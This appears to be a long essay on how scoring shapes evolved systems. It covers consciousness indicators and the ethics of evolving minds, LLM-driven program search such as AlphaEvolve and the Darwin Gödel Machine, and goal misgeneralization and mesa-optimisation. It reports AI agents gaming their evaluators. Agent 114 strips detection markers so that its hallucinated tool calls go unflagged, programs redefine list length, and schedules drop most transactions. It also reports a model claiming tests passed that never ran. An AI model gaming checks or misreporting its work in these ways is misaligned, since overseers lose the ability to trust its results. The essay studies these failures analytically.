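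This is why Birch wants markers based on a system's internal computations, which a language model cannot game. An evolutionary algorithm that scores internal structure removes that protection, because mutation and selection shape that structure directly. An indicator that evolves without being scored is much better evidence of consciousness than one the experimenter rewarded. Butlin, Bayne and colleagues (2026) discuss mimicry further in *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants*.

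### Three scores, three winners

Suppose a simulated population contains four networks. The lattice is a dense mesh of feedback connections that controls no muscles. The workspace network has modules that compete for a shared channel and a monitor that checks their output, but its creature barely moves. The flincher has no feedback and connects damage sensors to muscles, so its creature recoils when hit and limps until it heals. The forager's creature remembers where it found food, and its network shows some signs of feedback, a workspace and a response to damage.

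| Network | Φ of the wiring | Indicators met, of 14 | Average human rating of apparent feeling, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Workspace network | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Flincher | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Forager | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The lattice scores highest on Φ, the workspace network on indicators and the flincher on human ratings. The flincher comes last on the other two scores. In tournaments of two, the top-ranked network has a 44% chance of being picked each time a parent is chosen, and the last-ranked network has a 6% chance. The workspace network scores badly on Φ partly because all its traffic passes through one channel, which helps it meet the indicators but lowers its integration.

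The experimenter has no equivalent for consciousness of the erasure test for memory. If only one of the four networks is conscious, the disagreement shows that at least two of the scores rank the wrong network first, but not which ones. Agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because all three methods rely on evidence from people and could share a mistake.

The forager comes second on every score, so it would win if she added up the ranks. Adding them may be a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know which theory to believe, but the sum doesn't measure consciousness, and a run that selects on it could settle on networks that are mediocre by every theory's measure. If the whole population runs on an ordinary computer, then according to IIT none of the four networks has the integrated structure in its wiring diagram, and the choice between them affects only which one is worth building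 in hardware.

### The moral cost of being wrong

An experiment that fails to evolve memory wastes some computer time, but one that succeeds in evolving consciousness may create a creature that suffers. Marshall and colleagues say that mistakes about whether a machine is conscious have severe consequences either way. Denying consciousness where it exists would create "a new class of sentient slaves", and attributing it where it doesn't exist would divert limited resources to machines that feel nothing. Birch adds that campaigns for unfeeling machines could draw attention away from animals that do suffer.

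The three scores make different mistakes likely. People who judge by behaviour might protect the flincher and delete the lattice, and they would be wrong about both if IIT is right and both have been built. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) links the indicators to duties of protection and gives thresholds for when those duties begin. An experimenter who selects for the indicators would push her population towards such thresholds whether or not any of its members felt anything.

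Evolution raises the stakes because it creates so many candidates and discards most of them. Each condition in the neuro-correlate experiments by Schossau and colleagues involved about 128 million evaluations. Those networks were tiny, and Birch does not consider even the roundworm *C. elegans* a sentience candidate, his term for a system whose possibility of feeling is realistic enough that ignoring it would be irresponsible. But evolving larger networks would involve a similar number of evaluations if computing power allowed.

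Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a certain kind of network suffers. Networks of the same kind probably all suffer or none do, so the experimenter is taking a small chance that all 128 million suffer, rather than producing about 128 sufferers. Repeating the run with the same kind of network would make any harm larger but no more likely.

Evolution might also favour suffering in particular. Pain helps animals avoid injury, and the fitness function rewards creatures that avoid injury regardless of what they feel. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether a machine could have the function of pain without the suffering, and doubts it. If those doubts are correct, worlds full of predators and damage, which are among the most natural ones to build, are the riskiest places to evolve a mind.

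### Metzinger's moratorium and the case against it

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. He argues that nobody knows what produces experience, and that computers could multiply any mistake into what he calls an explosion of suffering. The ban would come with more research into the risks, and according to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), it could end or change before 2050 if knowledge improved. Birch compares the situation to factory farming, which would have been far easier to prevent in the 1950s than it is to reverse now.

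The ban's scope is hard to define. Birch points out that most AI researchers don't believe they risk creating feelings, so they don't do it "knowingly", though they could still be reckless, like a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely. Without the word "knowingly", regulators would have to decide which systems are dangerous, and nobody knows that. Birch considers limiting the ban to work with a clear path to sentience candidates. That would cover artificially evolved nervous systems, including very simple ones, but not the language models that started the public debate.

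A ban would also have drawbacks, because simulated nervous systems could teach researchers about living ones and eventually replace some animal experiments. Birch asks whether a less harmful measure would reduce the risk enough, and he leans towards licences and a code of practice. Researchers would have to justify their work to an independent panel, publish any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals, and report how many sentience candidates they create. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as it stands. His argument requires only a real possibility of machine consciousness, so he can grant that it is unlikely, but the argument fails if the idea makes no sense.

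In evolutionary research, the strength of these objections depends on what the experiment selects for. A broad ban could stop someone from evolving a robot controller that nobody expects to feel anything, which would be a real loss. The case for waiting is strongest for experiments that score candidates on consciousness directly, because they would clearly fall within a ban's scope and most of the benefits Birch lists don't require a conscious result. Birch still thinks a moratorium deserves public debate, and he admits that his own scheme also suffers from the lack of a test. A panel reviewing an evolutionary run would have to decide which of its millions of networks count as sentience candidates.

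## Scoring programs and agents evolved by language models

Recent evolutionary searches often produce computer programs instead of neural networks, and a large language model writes the mutations. The programs range from short routines that arrange circles in a square to complete coding agents. These searches have led to new kinds of exploit. Because the searches log every program and its score, researchers can count the exploits, which they could not do from the older anecdotes.

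Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, study AlphaEvolve, a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs.
2. It puts the parent's code into a prompt, often with other archived programs, and the language model writes a changed version.
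3. The evaluator runs the new program and returns a score.
4. The program enters the archive with its score.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) writes the evaluator as E(x) → (s(x), a(x)), where x is a program, s(x) is its score and a(x) is any other output from the evaluation. The archive lists every program evaluated so far, with its score and other output. A search strategy is a rule for building the next prompt from the archive, and the aim is to reach the highest score within a fixed number of evaluations.

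The loop is the same whatever the subject. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), the evolving program proposes the centres of some circles, and the evaluator computes a radius and returns it as the score. The mathematician still has to design an evaluator whose score reflects the intended mathematics.

AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for an answer rather than the answer itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and scored the program on that object. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of objects.

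### When the source of variation can read the scoring code

In the arena, the fitness function reduced everything a creature did to one number, which mutation didn't use. A language model's prompt can contain the task description, earlier scores, error messages and sometimes the scoring code. These can change the search a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in finite geometry. When they said in the prompt that a construction of a certain size was possible, the system immediately found much better constructions than before, and eventually found some of that size.

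A language model's ability to make several coordinated changes at once also makes exploits easier to find. Suppose an exploit needs three particular edits, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per offspring, and none of them raises the score alone. Random mutation produces all three together in about one in a billion offspring. A language model that can see how the evaluator works might write all three in one reply. Earlier searches missed many exploits, as well as many good solutions, because the intermediate forms scored poorly.

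Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, which requires an agent that responds to the measure, therefore becomes a real possibility. If the prompt asks for a higher score, the model can comply by exploiting the measure, even without any wish to cheat. Unlike with random mutation, the experimenter can state in the prompt what she wants and which changes to avoid. But the score won't reflect whether the model followed those instructions unless the evaluator checks for it.

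### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to coding agents that rewrite their own code but not their language model, like those of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The search starts with one agent. A parent reads the logs of its own benchmark tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The best agent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had two ancestors that scored below their parents. A search that always built on the best agent so far would not have built on either of them.

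Each search ran for 80 iterations. Polyglot, the second benchmark, has smaller tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
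| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved agent's Polyglot score drops from 38.0% on 50 tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent's score barely changes. This difference is expected under regressional Goodhart, because only the evolved agent was selected for its score on those 50 tasks. The evolved agent still scores much higher than the first agent on the full benchmark.

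Zhang and colleagues also tested each agent on the benchmark it was not evolved on, and they take the results as evidence that the agents acquired general skill and did not just adapt to one benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench supports this, because it does almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there. The agent evolved on Polyglot gives much weaker support, because its SWE-bench score rose by 4.5 points, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues expect some specialisation, since SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files and Polyglot tasks mostly require changes to one.

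The method also assumes an agent that solves more programming tasks is better at improving itself. Doubts about that assumption led to the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

### Two agents that scored 1.67 and 2.0

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a fault in the agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the agents used, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool when its prompt grew very long. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, though none had run.

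The fitness function for this experiment used three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent got up to one point for a log without such hallucinations. It could get a second point for using tools in every call to the model, but only if it passed the first check. The final score was the average over the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

To detect hallucinations, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model imitating the log would copy the markers, so the evaluator searched the model's own text for them.

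Over 150 iterations, the search produced two agents that stood out. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use, then tried several ways to stop the hallucinations, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judge that Agent 96 partly solved the problem and did not exploit the score.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still hallucinated. Its last modification removed the markers from the log, although the instructions said not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy into its imitations, so the evaluator found nothing. The edit looks like routine tidying, because it replaces the markers with another record format, which a comment in the code calls a "structured format". The edit alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to evade the check,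 but selection would reward it either way.

The failure resembles that of the GenProg program that deleted the files containing the correct answers. In both cases, the evaluator relied on evidence that the candidate could remove and counted missing evidence as success. A better rule would give no points to a log without markers when the system's own records show that tools ran.

The contrast between the two agents is less clear-cut than the difference in their scores. One method tried on the way to agent 96 was to delete false claims from the output, which also deletes the text that the evaluator searches. This helps the user, who no longer reads about tests that never ran, but the model may hallucinate as often as before. Whether this counts as a solution depends on whether the goal is an honest report or a model that doesn't hallucinate.

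Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They found that agents exploited the score more often when the functions were visible, but they give no counts. Hiding the functions wasn't enough in the case of Agent 114, because the markers were in code that the agent could edit.

### What AlphaEvolve's users found

AlphaEvolve's evaluator is separate from the evolving program, and the program cannot edit it. This rules out some exploits, but the evaluator still has to process whatever the program returns.

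Georgiev and colleagues tried 67 mathematical problems and report what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at sample points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. Another cause was evaluators that queried a cheap language model, whose answers were unreliable.

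Mathematicians can often confirm a winning candidate without relying on its score. For one family of constructions, the reasoning system Deep Think derived a formula and a proof, and Georgiev and colleagues compared the formula with computed values. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line.

In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, 11 mathematicians from outside the company ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One of them found that a program had defined its own type of list and redefined how its length was calculated. Python allows this, so when an evaluator checks how many points such a list contains, the candidate's own code determines the result. During earlier work with users inside the company, some programs had raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of value. Neither method required the candidate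 to alter the evaluator.

To catch such problems early, the team added a critique agent, a language model that reviews an experiment before it starts. Its prompt lists patterns that had led to exploits during AlphaEvolve's development. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the agent spotted common patterns effectively, but exploits still often emerged after evolution began. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

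The critique agent missed exploits partly because it examined the evaluator before any evolved program existed, and its information was mainly about past exploits. A similar reviewer for the winning programs might catch more, as long as the search didn't use its verdict to select programs. The study doesn't report how many exploits were caught or missed, and Bäuerle and colleagues, who built the tool, acknowledge that there is limited evidence that such aids work. Participants guarded against exploits mostly by running a short experiment, inspecting the results, correcting the evaluator and starting again.

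The old problem of partial credit also came up. One mathematician wanted a small set of hyperplanes, or flat cuts in many dimensions, that together sliced every edge of a shape. Scoring only complete solutions, by their number of hyperplanes, gave the search too little guidance, so he and the AlphaEvolve team discussed rewarding sets that missed a few edges. He warned that a set slicing 99% of the edges might look nothing like one slicing all of them. They settled on a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

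### Predicted and noisy scores

Testing an evolved agent can be expensive. Testing one scaffold, meaning the prompts and code that organise calls to a language model, typically costs $1 to $10, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). One way to save money is to predict candidates' scores and test only the most promising ones.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses predicted scores to choose which edits to a coding agent to test. Each search begins by testing 96 edits on 16 programming tasks, four times each, and fitting a linear formula that predicts an edit's score from the parent's measured score and eight numbers derived from the edit's text. At each later step, the language model proposes eight edits, and the search tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

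Such a prediction is a proxy for a proxy, like the networks that learned a user's taste in pictures. Its rank correlation with the measured scores was only 0.18 to 0.34. Suppose that a prediction correlates 0.3 with the benchmark score, that the benchmark score correlates 0.7 with real ability, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The prediction then correlates 0.21 with ability. Choosing the best of eight edits by prediction raises ability by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, while testing all eight and choosing by score raises it by about 1.0. Choosing by prediction can still be worthwhile, because it needs one test instead of eight.

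Darzi and colleagues gave every search method the same number of tests and scored each final agent on tasks the search had never used. The figures are averages over twelve runs.

| Method | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of the 96 initial edits | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
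| Choice by the parent's score alone | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Choice by predicted score | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

The predictions rank first in all four columns, but some leads are small. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the lead over Huxley-Gödel selection is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7. The 96 initial edits needed to set up the predictions used about two-thirds of all tests on Polyglot and 72% on HumanEval+, so the method moved most of its testing to the start without reducing the total.

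A bad prediction does limited harm because the predicted score determines only which edit to test, while measured scores determine which agents stay in the archive and which one wins. A predicted score that is too high wastes one round of tests, but if the search bred directly from predictions, nothing would correct the error. The measurements don't protect against exploits of the benchmark itself, because the formula is fitted to benchmark scores and would come to favour edits that resemble successful exploits.

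Noise alone can make measured scores misleading. Gideoni and colleagues examined searches for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The winning scaffolds were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on a later year's questions than on the questions used to select them. The accuracy of a simple hand-designed method, a majority vote among several answers, fell by only about 5 points, so the later questions were probably also harder.

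Luck could account for much of the remaining drop. The researchers' noise estimates imply that a scaffold's score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points when it attempts each question three times. Among 50 equally good scaffolds, the luckiest would look about 5 points better than it is. When the researchers retested the winning scaffolds with ten attempts per question, the scaffolds' accuracy on the original questions was lower than first reported. Retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing one led to a better choice, which did about as well as a majority vote among ten answers.

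### Evolution compared with independent sampling

A language model can write good programs without evolution. To test whether selection helps, a researcher can ask the same model for many separate programs and compare the best one with the best evolved program.

Gideoni and colleagues tested this method and a second one that works in rounds. In each round, it shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. The fitness function therefore doesn't affect which programs become parents, and the researcher uses it only to pick the final winner.

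With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, on four of nine mathematical problems. A method that picks parents at random did so on six. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. Each of these simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems that call for good approximate solutions.

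How the researchers posed a problem often mattered more than how they searched. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other methods matched it. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, every method they tried reached 0.3482. Advice in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve found a known circle packing in all three runs with expert advice, but in only one of three with minimal advice. A new system can therefore seem better than an old one because its prompt contains more mathematics.

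The number of runs can also change which method appears best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods, running each 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. In one task, planning how to broadcast data between computers, EvoX had the lowest average score per run but the highest score when only the best of 40 runs was kept.

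Another task was to schedule 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked that a schedule didn't repeat a transaction, but not that it included every transaction.

| Method | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 |
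| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 |

Ranking the methods by their best of 40 runs gives the reverse of ranking them by transactions scheduled. AdaEvolve's top-scoring program placed one transaction from each batch and skipped the other 297, much as GenProg's sorting program returned an empty list. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended this way, so a researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing the exploit in one run and about a 15% chance in three. The exploit also inflates AdaEvolve's average. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which is below the average of either rival method.

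More runs make a comparison more reliable, but they make an exploit more likely to win. Selection also spreads exploits within a run. The same team reports in a second paper that in the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing search methods by tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which largely determine what a call costs. A prompt for an evolutionary step carries the parent's code and part of the archive, so each evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Researchers who compare equal numbers of programs therefore give evolution nearly six times the computing budget on average.

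The team compared the methods again at equal token counts, across 15 pairs of task and method, and checked the winning programs. Evolution's advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 pairs, including one where sampling did slightly better. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the advantage was 23% to 28%. That problem asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Repeatedly modifying a good program kept producing better results on this problem.

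Checking for exploits changed the measured advantage much more than comparing at equal tokens did. At equal tokens, the average advantage was 7% with the checks and would have been about 35% without them, mostly because of the program that scheduled three transactions. Switching from equal numbers of programs to equal tokens lowered the average with checks only from 9% to 7%.

The checks also provide something close to a rate of exploits. Each run in the table contributes its own best program.

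| Task | What the evaluator failed to rule out | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Leaving out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Data broadcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Data broadcast | Understating the price of the plan | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model to users | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |

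For the language-model server, a separate check excluded the degenerate programs from the published comparison. The evaluators for the two geometry tasks verified the whole output, and neither task produced an exploit. Rerunning a program isn't always a sufficient check. For example, a broadcast plan with a false price returned the same price every time, and the researchers could expose it only by comparing the plan with the actual network.

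These rates come from one main model, gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three non-geometry tasks, no winning program left out transactions, and evolution's average advantage at equal tokens was 30%. On the broadcast task, the advantage was more than 50%, compared with close to zero with gpt-5-mini. The main comparison could also understate what evolution can do, because it stopped when the independent samples ran out, while the evolved programs were still improving.

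A large reported gain can therefore be real without being evidence that evolution produced it. Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with two reduced versions of itself, but not with a large set of independent edits to the first agent. Such edits might account for part of the gain. In experiments by Darzi and colleagues, the best of 96 initial edits, all within two steps of the first agent, achieved between 28% and 65% of the full search's improvement.

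## Why a high score does not determine what an evolved mind pursues

A stricter evaluator would have caught the program that scheduled three transactions out of 300. But even if an evaluator is so strict that every high score comes from doing the task properly, the experimenter knows only what her candidates did in the situations she tested. If two candidates behave alike in those situations for different reasons, they get the same score, and selection can't favor either. The difference may appear only in new situations.

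### Coins at the right-hand end

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

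On the training levels, seeking coins and running right earn exactly the same points. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to optimise something other than its training reward. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, list the term among closely related names for exploiting the score. There is a useful difference, though. An agent that exploits the score gets a high one, while an agent that runs past the coin gets a low one as soon as the coin moves. (The networks that ate every other item, described earlier, would have failed in the same way once the order changed.)

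The agents could have been heading for the end wall rather than just running right, so Langosco and colleagues let them pass through it. Agents that reached the wall kept going in all 114 cases. But the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which means the same trained system contained two different stand-ins for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall.

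The same paper also tested agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. In another of the paper's mazes, agents earned points for opening chests, which required keys, and chests outnumbered keys two to one. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of the keys.

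These experiments, published at a conference in 2022, are now mainly of historical interest because they used small networks in simple games. Later that year, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) showed how easily a success rate can be misread as partial interest in coins. Its standard agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%.

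All these agents learned by reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary algorithm would have the same problem. Suppose a population contains coin-seekers and right-runners that each finish 90% of levels. If the coin is always on the right, only chance decides which kind spreads. Suppose instead that the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, and that runners that finish those levels hit it by accident about 55% of the time. Over 100 levels, a seeker collects about 0.8 more coins than a runner. Each total varies by about 3 coins by chance, so a seeker beats a runner in only about 57% of tournaments between them. In a large population, that is enough to increase the share of seekers from 1% to half in roughly 30 generations.

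Langosco and colleagues likewise found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The failure was harder to reduce in their maze, where agents kept using location as a guide until the goal's possible positions covered a large region. In either case, the experimenter has to know which feature to vary. She would think of moving the coin only if she had already considered that an agent might learn to run right.

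A designer also needs to tell a wrong goal from a loss of ability. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule of behaviour. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had about a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

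### Minds that search for plans

The right-runner's behaviour looks directed at something, but a fixed set of reflexes could produce it without any planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) studies optimisers, which it defines as systems that search internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective they represent. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything.

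When one optimiser produces another, there are two objectives. The base objective is the one the outer search selects on, which in evolution is the fitness function. The mesa-objective is the one the resulting mind uses to choose its actions. If the mind chooses perfectly by its own standard, the relationship is

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the mind's parameters and π_θ for its behaviour. The outer search picks the θ whose behaviour scores best. The mesa-objective, O_mesa, affects that choice only through the behaviour it produces, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in the tests get the same score.

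Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the score depends only on the lamp. A mind that wants light and a mind that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that the lamp earns the score, but this doesn't help if selection depends only on what each mind does. A fitness function that returns a single total at the end of a run also discards the timing.

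Selection might even favour a mind with the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, it would have to work out that an injury slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply dislikes pain doesn't need to work this out and can put that effort into better plans. In a complicated world, a mind that pursues good proxies directly could therefore outscore a mind of the same size that pursues the score itself.

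Artificial evolution may or may not produce such minds. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to be more likely when the brain has memory and when a compact genome has to specify a large brain, since a search procedure is a short way to encode complex behaviour. Many of the small networks described earlier weren't compressed in this way, because their genotypes listed every connection strength. A partly evolved planner may also be useless, so evolution might never reach a complete one. The CoinRun experiments don't settle the question, as Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisers.

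### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the one clear case of selection producing minds that plan. The argument from this case has five steps:

1. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies. To a first approximation, it scores organisms on inclusive genetic fitness, which counts their own reproduction and the help they give to relatives carrying the same genes.
2. It produced human brains, which choose actions by planning towards goals.
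3. People's goals are things like food, company and love. Few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.
4. Selection on one criterion therefore produced minds that value other things.
5. An evolutionary algorithm also selects on a criterion, so the minds it produces need not value what the score measures.

The words "need not" are important because a single example can show that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that it is possible. They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

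One objection is that evolution succeeded. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence enormously increased human reproductive success, and that the historical record contains no ruins left by species that became too intelligent to reproduce. A comment on *The evolution argument sucks* rates human reproduction as far better than chance and far below the optimum, and leaves open whether that counts as aligned. Step 4 concerns values rather than these results. The proxies that people pursue have led to billions of descendants, but people could still pursue those proxies even if they stopped leading to children.

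### Pope's objections

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that people don't value genetic fitness but denies that we can learn much about AI from this. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly disputes a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more general while earlier safeguards stop working. Pope applies the same reasoning to values, both in that piece and in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Four of his points bear on steps 4 and 5.

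Evolution selects genomes, and a genome specifies how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but not what the person ends up wanting. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, and selection then acts once. Ordinary AI training instead adjusts the network that makes the decisions.

Modern humans are also new products of that learning process, rather than adults raised on the savannah and then tested in a city. Because people today grow up with different experiences, Pope compares them to a second training run on different data. The results of two such runs should differ more than those of one trained system in two settings.

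His third point is that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't favour brains that found the concept rewarding. He expects AI systems to have a concept of human values during training.

Lastly, evolution didn't intervene when learning went wrong. People like ice cream because eating it activates reward circuits that evolved for other foods. A developer can withhold reward for unwanted behaviour, though Pope grants that this isn't easy, especially when a learned model supplies the reward.

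The last remedy works only if the unwanted behaviour occurs while the developer is watching. On the training levels, the right-runner did nothing she would have wanted to discourage.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the point about new training runs isn't reassuring, because it means that values depend heavily on the details of training, which developers keep changing. He also argues that if humans had turned out to consciously maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would have treated that as evidence, so the opposite finding must be evidence too.

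Pope replied in the comments that such a world was close to impossible. Given how evolution works, he would expect modern and ancestral behaviour to diverge even if learners did exactly what their rewards taught them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an observation that was almost certain either way is still evidence, but very weak evidence. Pope's answer relies on the two-level structure of human evolution, so how well it applies to an experiment in artificial evolution depends on whether the experiment has that structure too.

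### When the minds really do evolve

Pope lists differences between evolution and the way companies train AI. Some of them disappear if somebody evolves a mind instead. The table covers three kinds of experiment: genotypes that set every connection, genotypes that set up a learning process, and instructions evolved for a fixed language model. An objection "lapses" where the experiment resembles human evolution in the respect Pope singled out.

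| Pope's objection | Genotype sets the connections | Genotype sets up learning | Instructions for a language model evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution shaped a learning process, not the finished mind | Holds | Lapses | Holds |
| Modern humans are new training runs | Holds | Lapses if new individuals grow up in the new setting | Holds |
| Ancestral humans had no concept of the criterion | Lapses | Lapses unless the creatures can acquire the concept | Holds |
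| Evolution never intervened | Holds | Holds | Holds |

In the arena, selection acts directly on the connections that steer the creature, so CoinRun is a closer precedent than human history, even though the process is genetic. Human history becomes much more relevant when creatures learn during their lives, as in the experiment with nutritious and poisonous objects. Selection would shape what these creatures find rewarding, and their experience would determine what they come to seek. Their descendants could develop different aims in a new world without any genetic change.

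The difference in scale remains even there. A simulated creature that makes a thousand learning updates per generation makes far fewer than 1.2 billion, so learning during its lifetime can override less of what selection built. The third objection doesn't apply to small networks because they have no concepts of anything like fitness. This removes one of Pope's reasons for optimism, though it doesn't make a bad outcome certain.

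The fourth objection holds in every column because the experimenter can stop a run and change the score, which natural selection can't do. This helps only if she can recognise the wrong goal, which is much easier when the intended target is coins than when it is consciousness.

### Language models in a simulated market

In a recent experiment, selection changed something that nobody scored. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task. In every round, the agents had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

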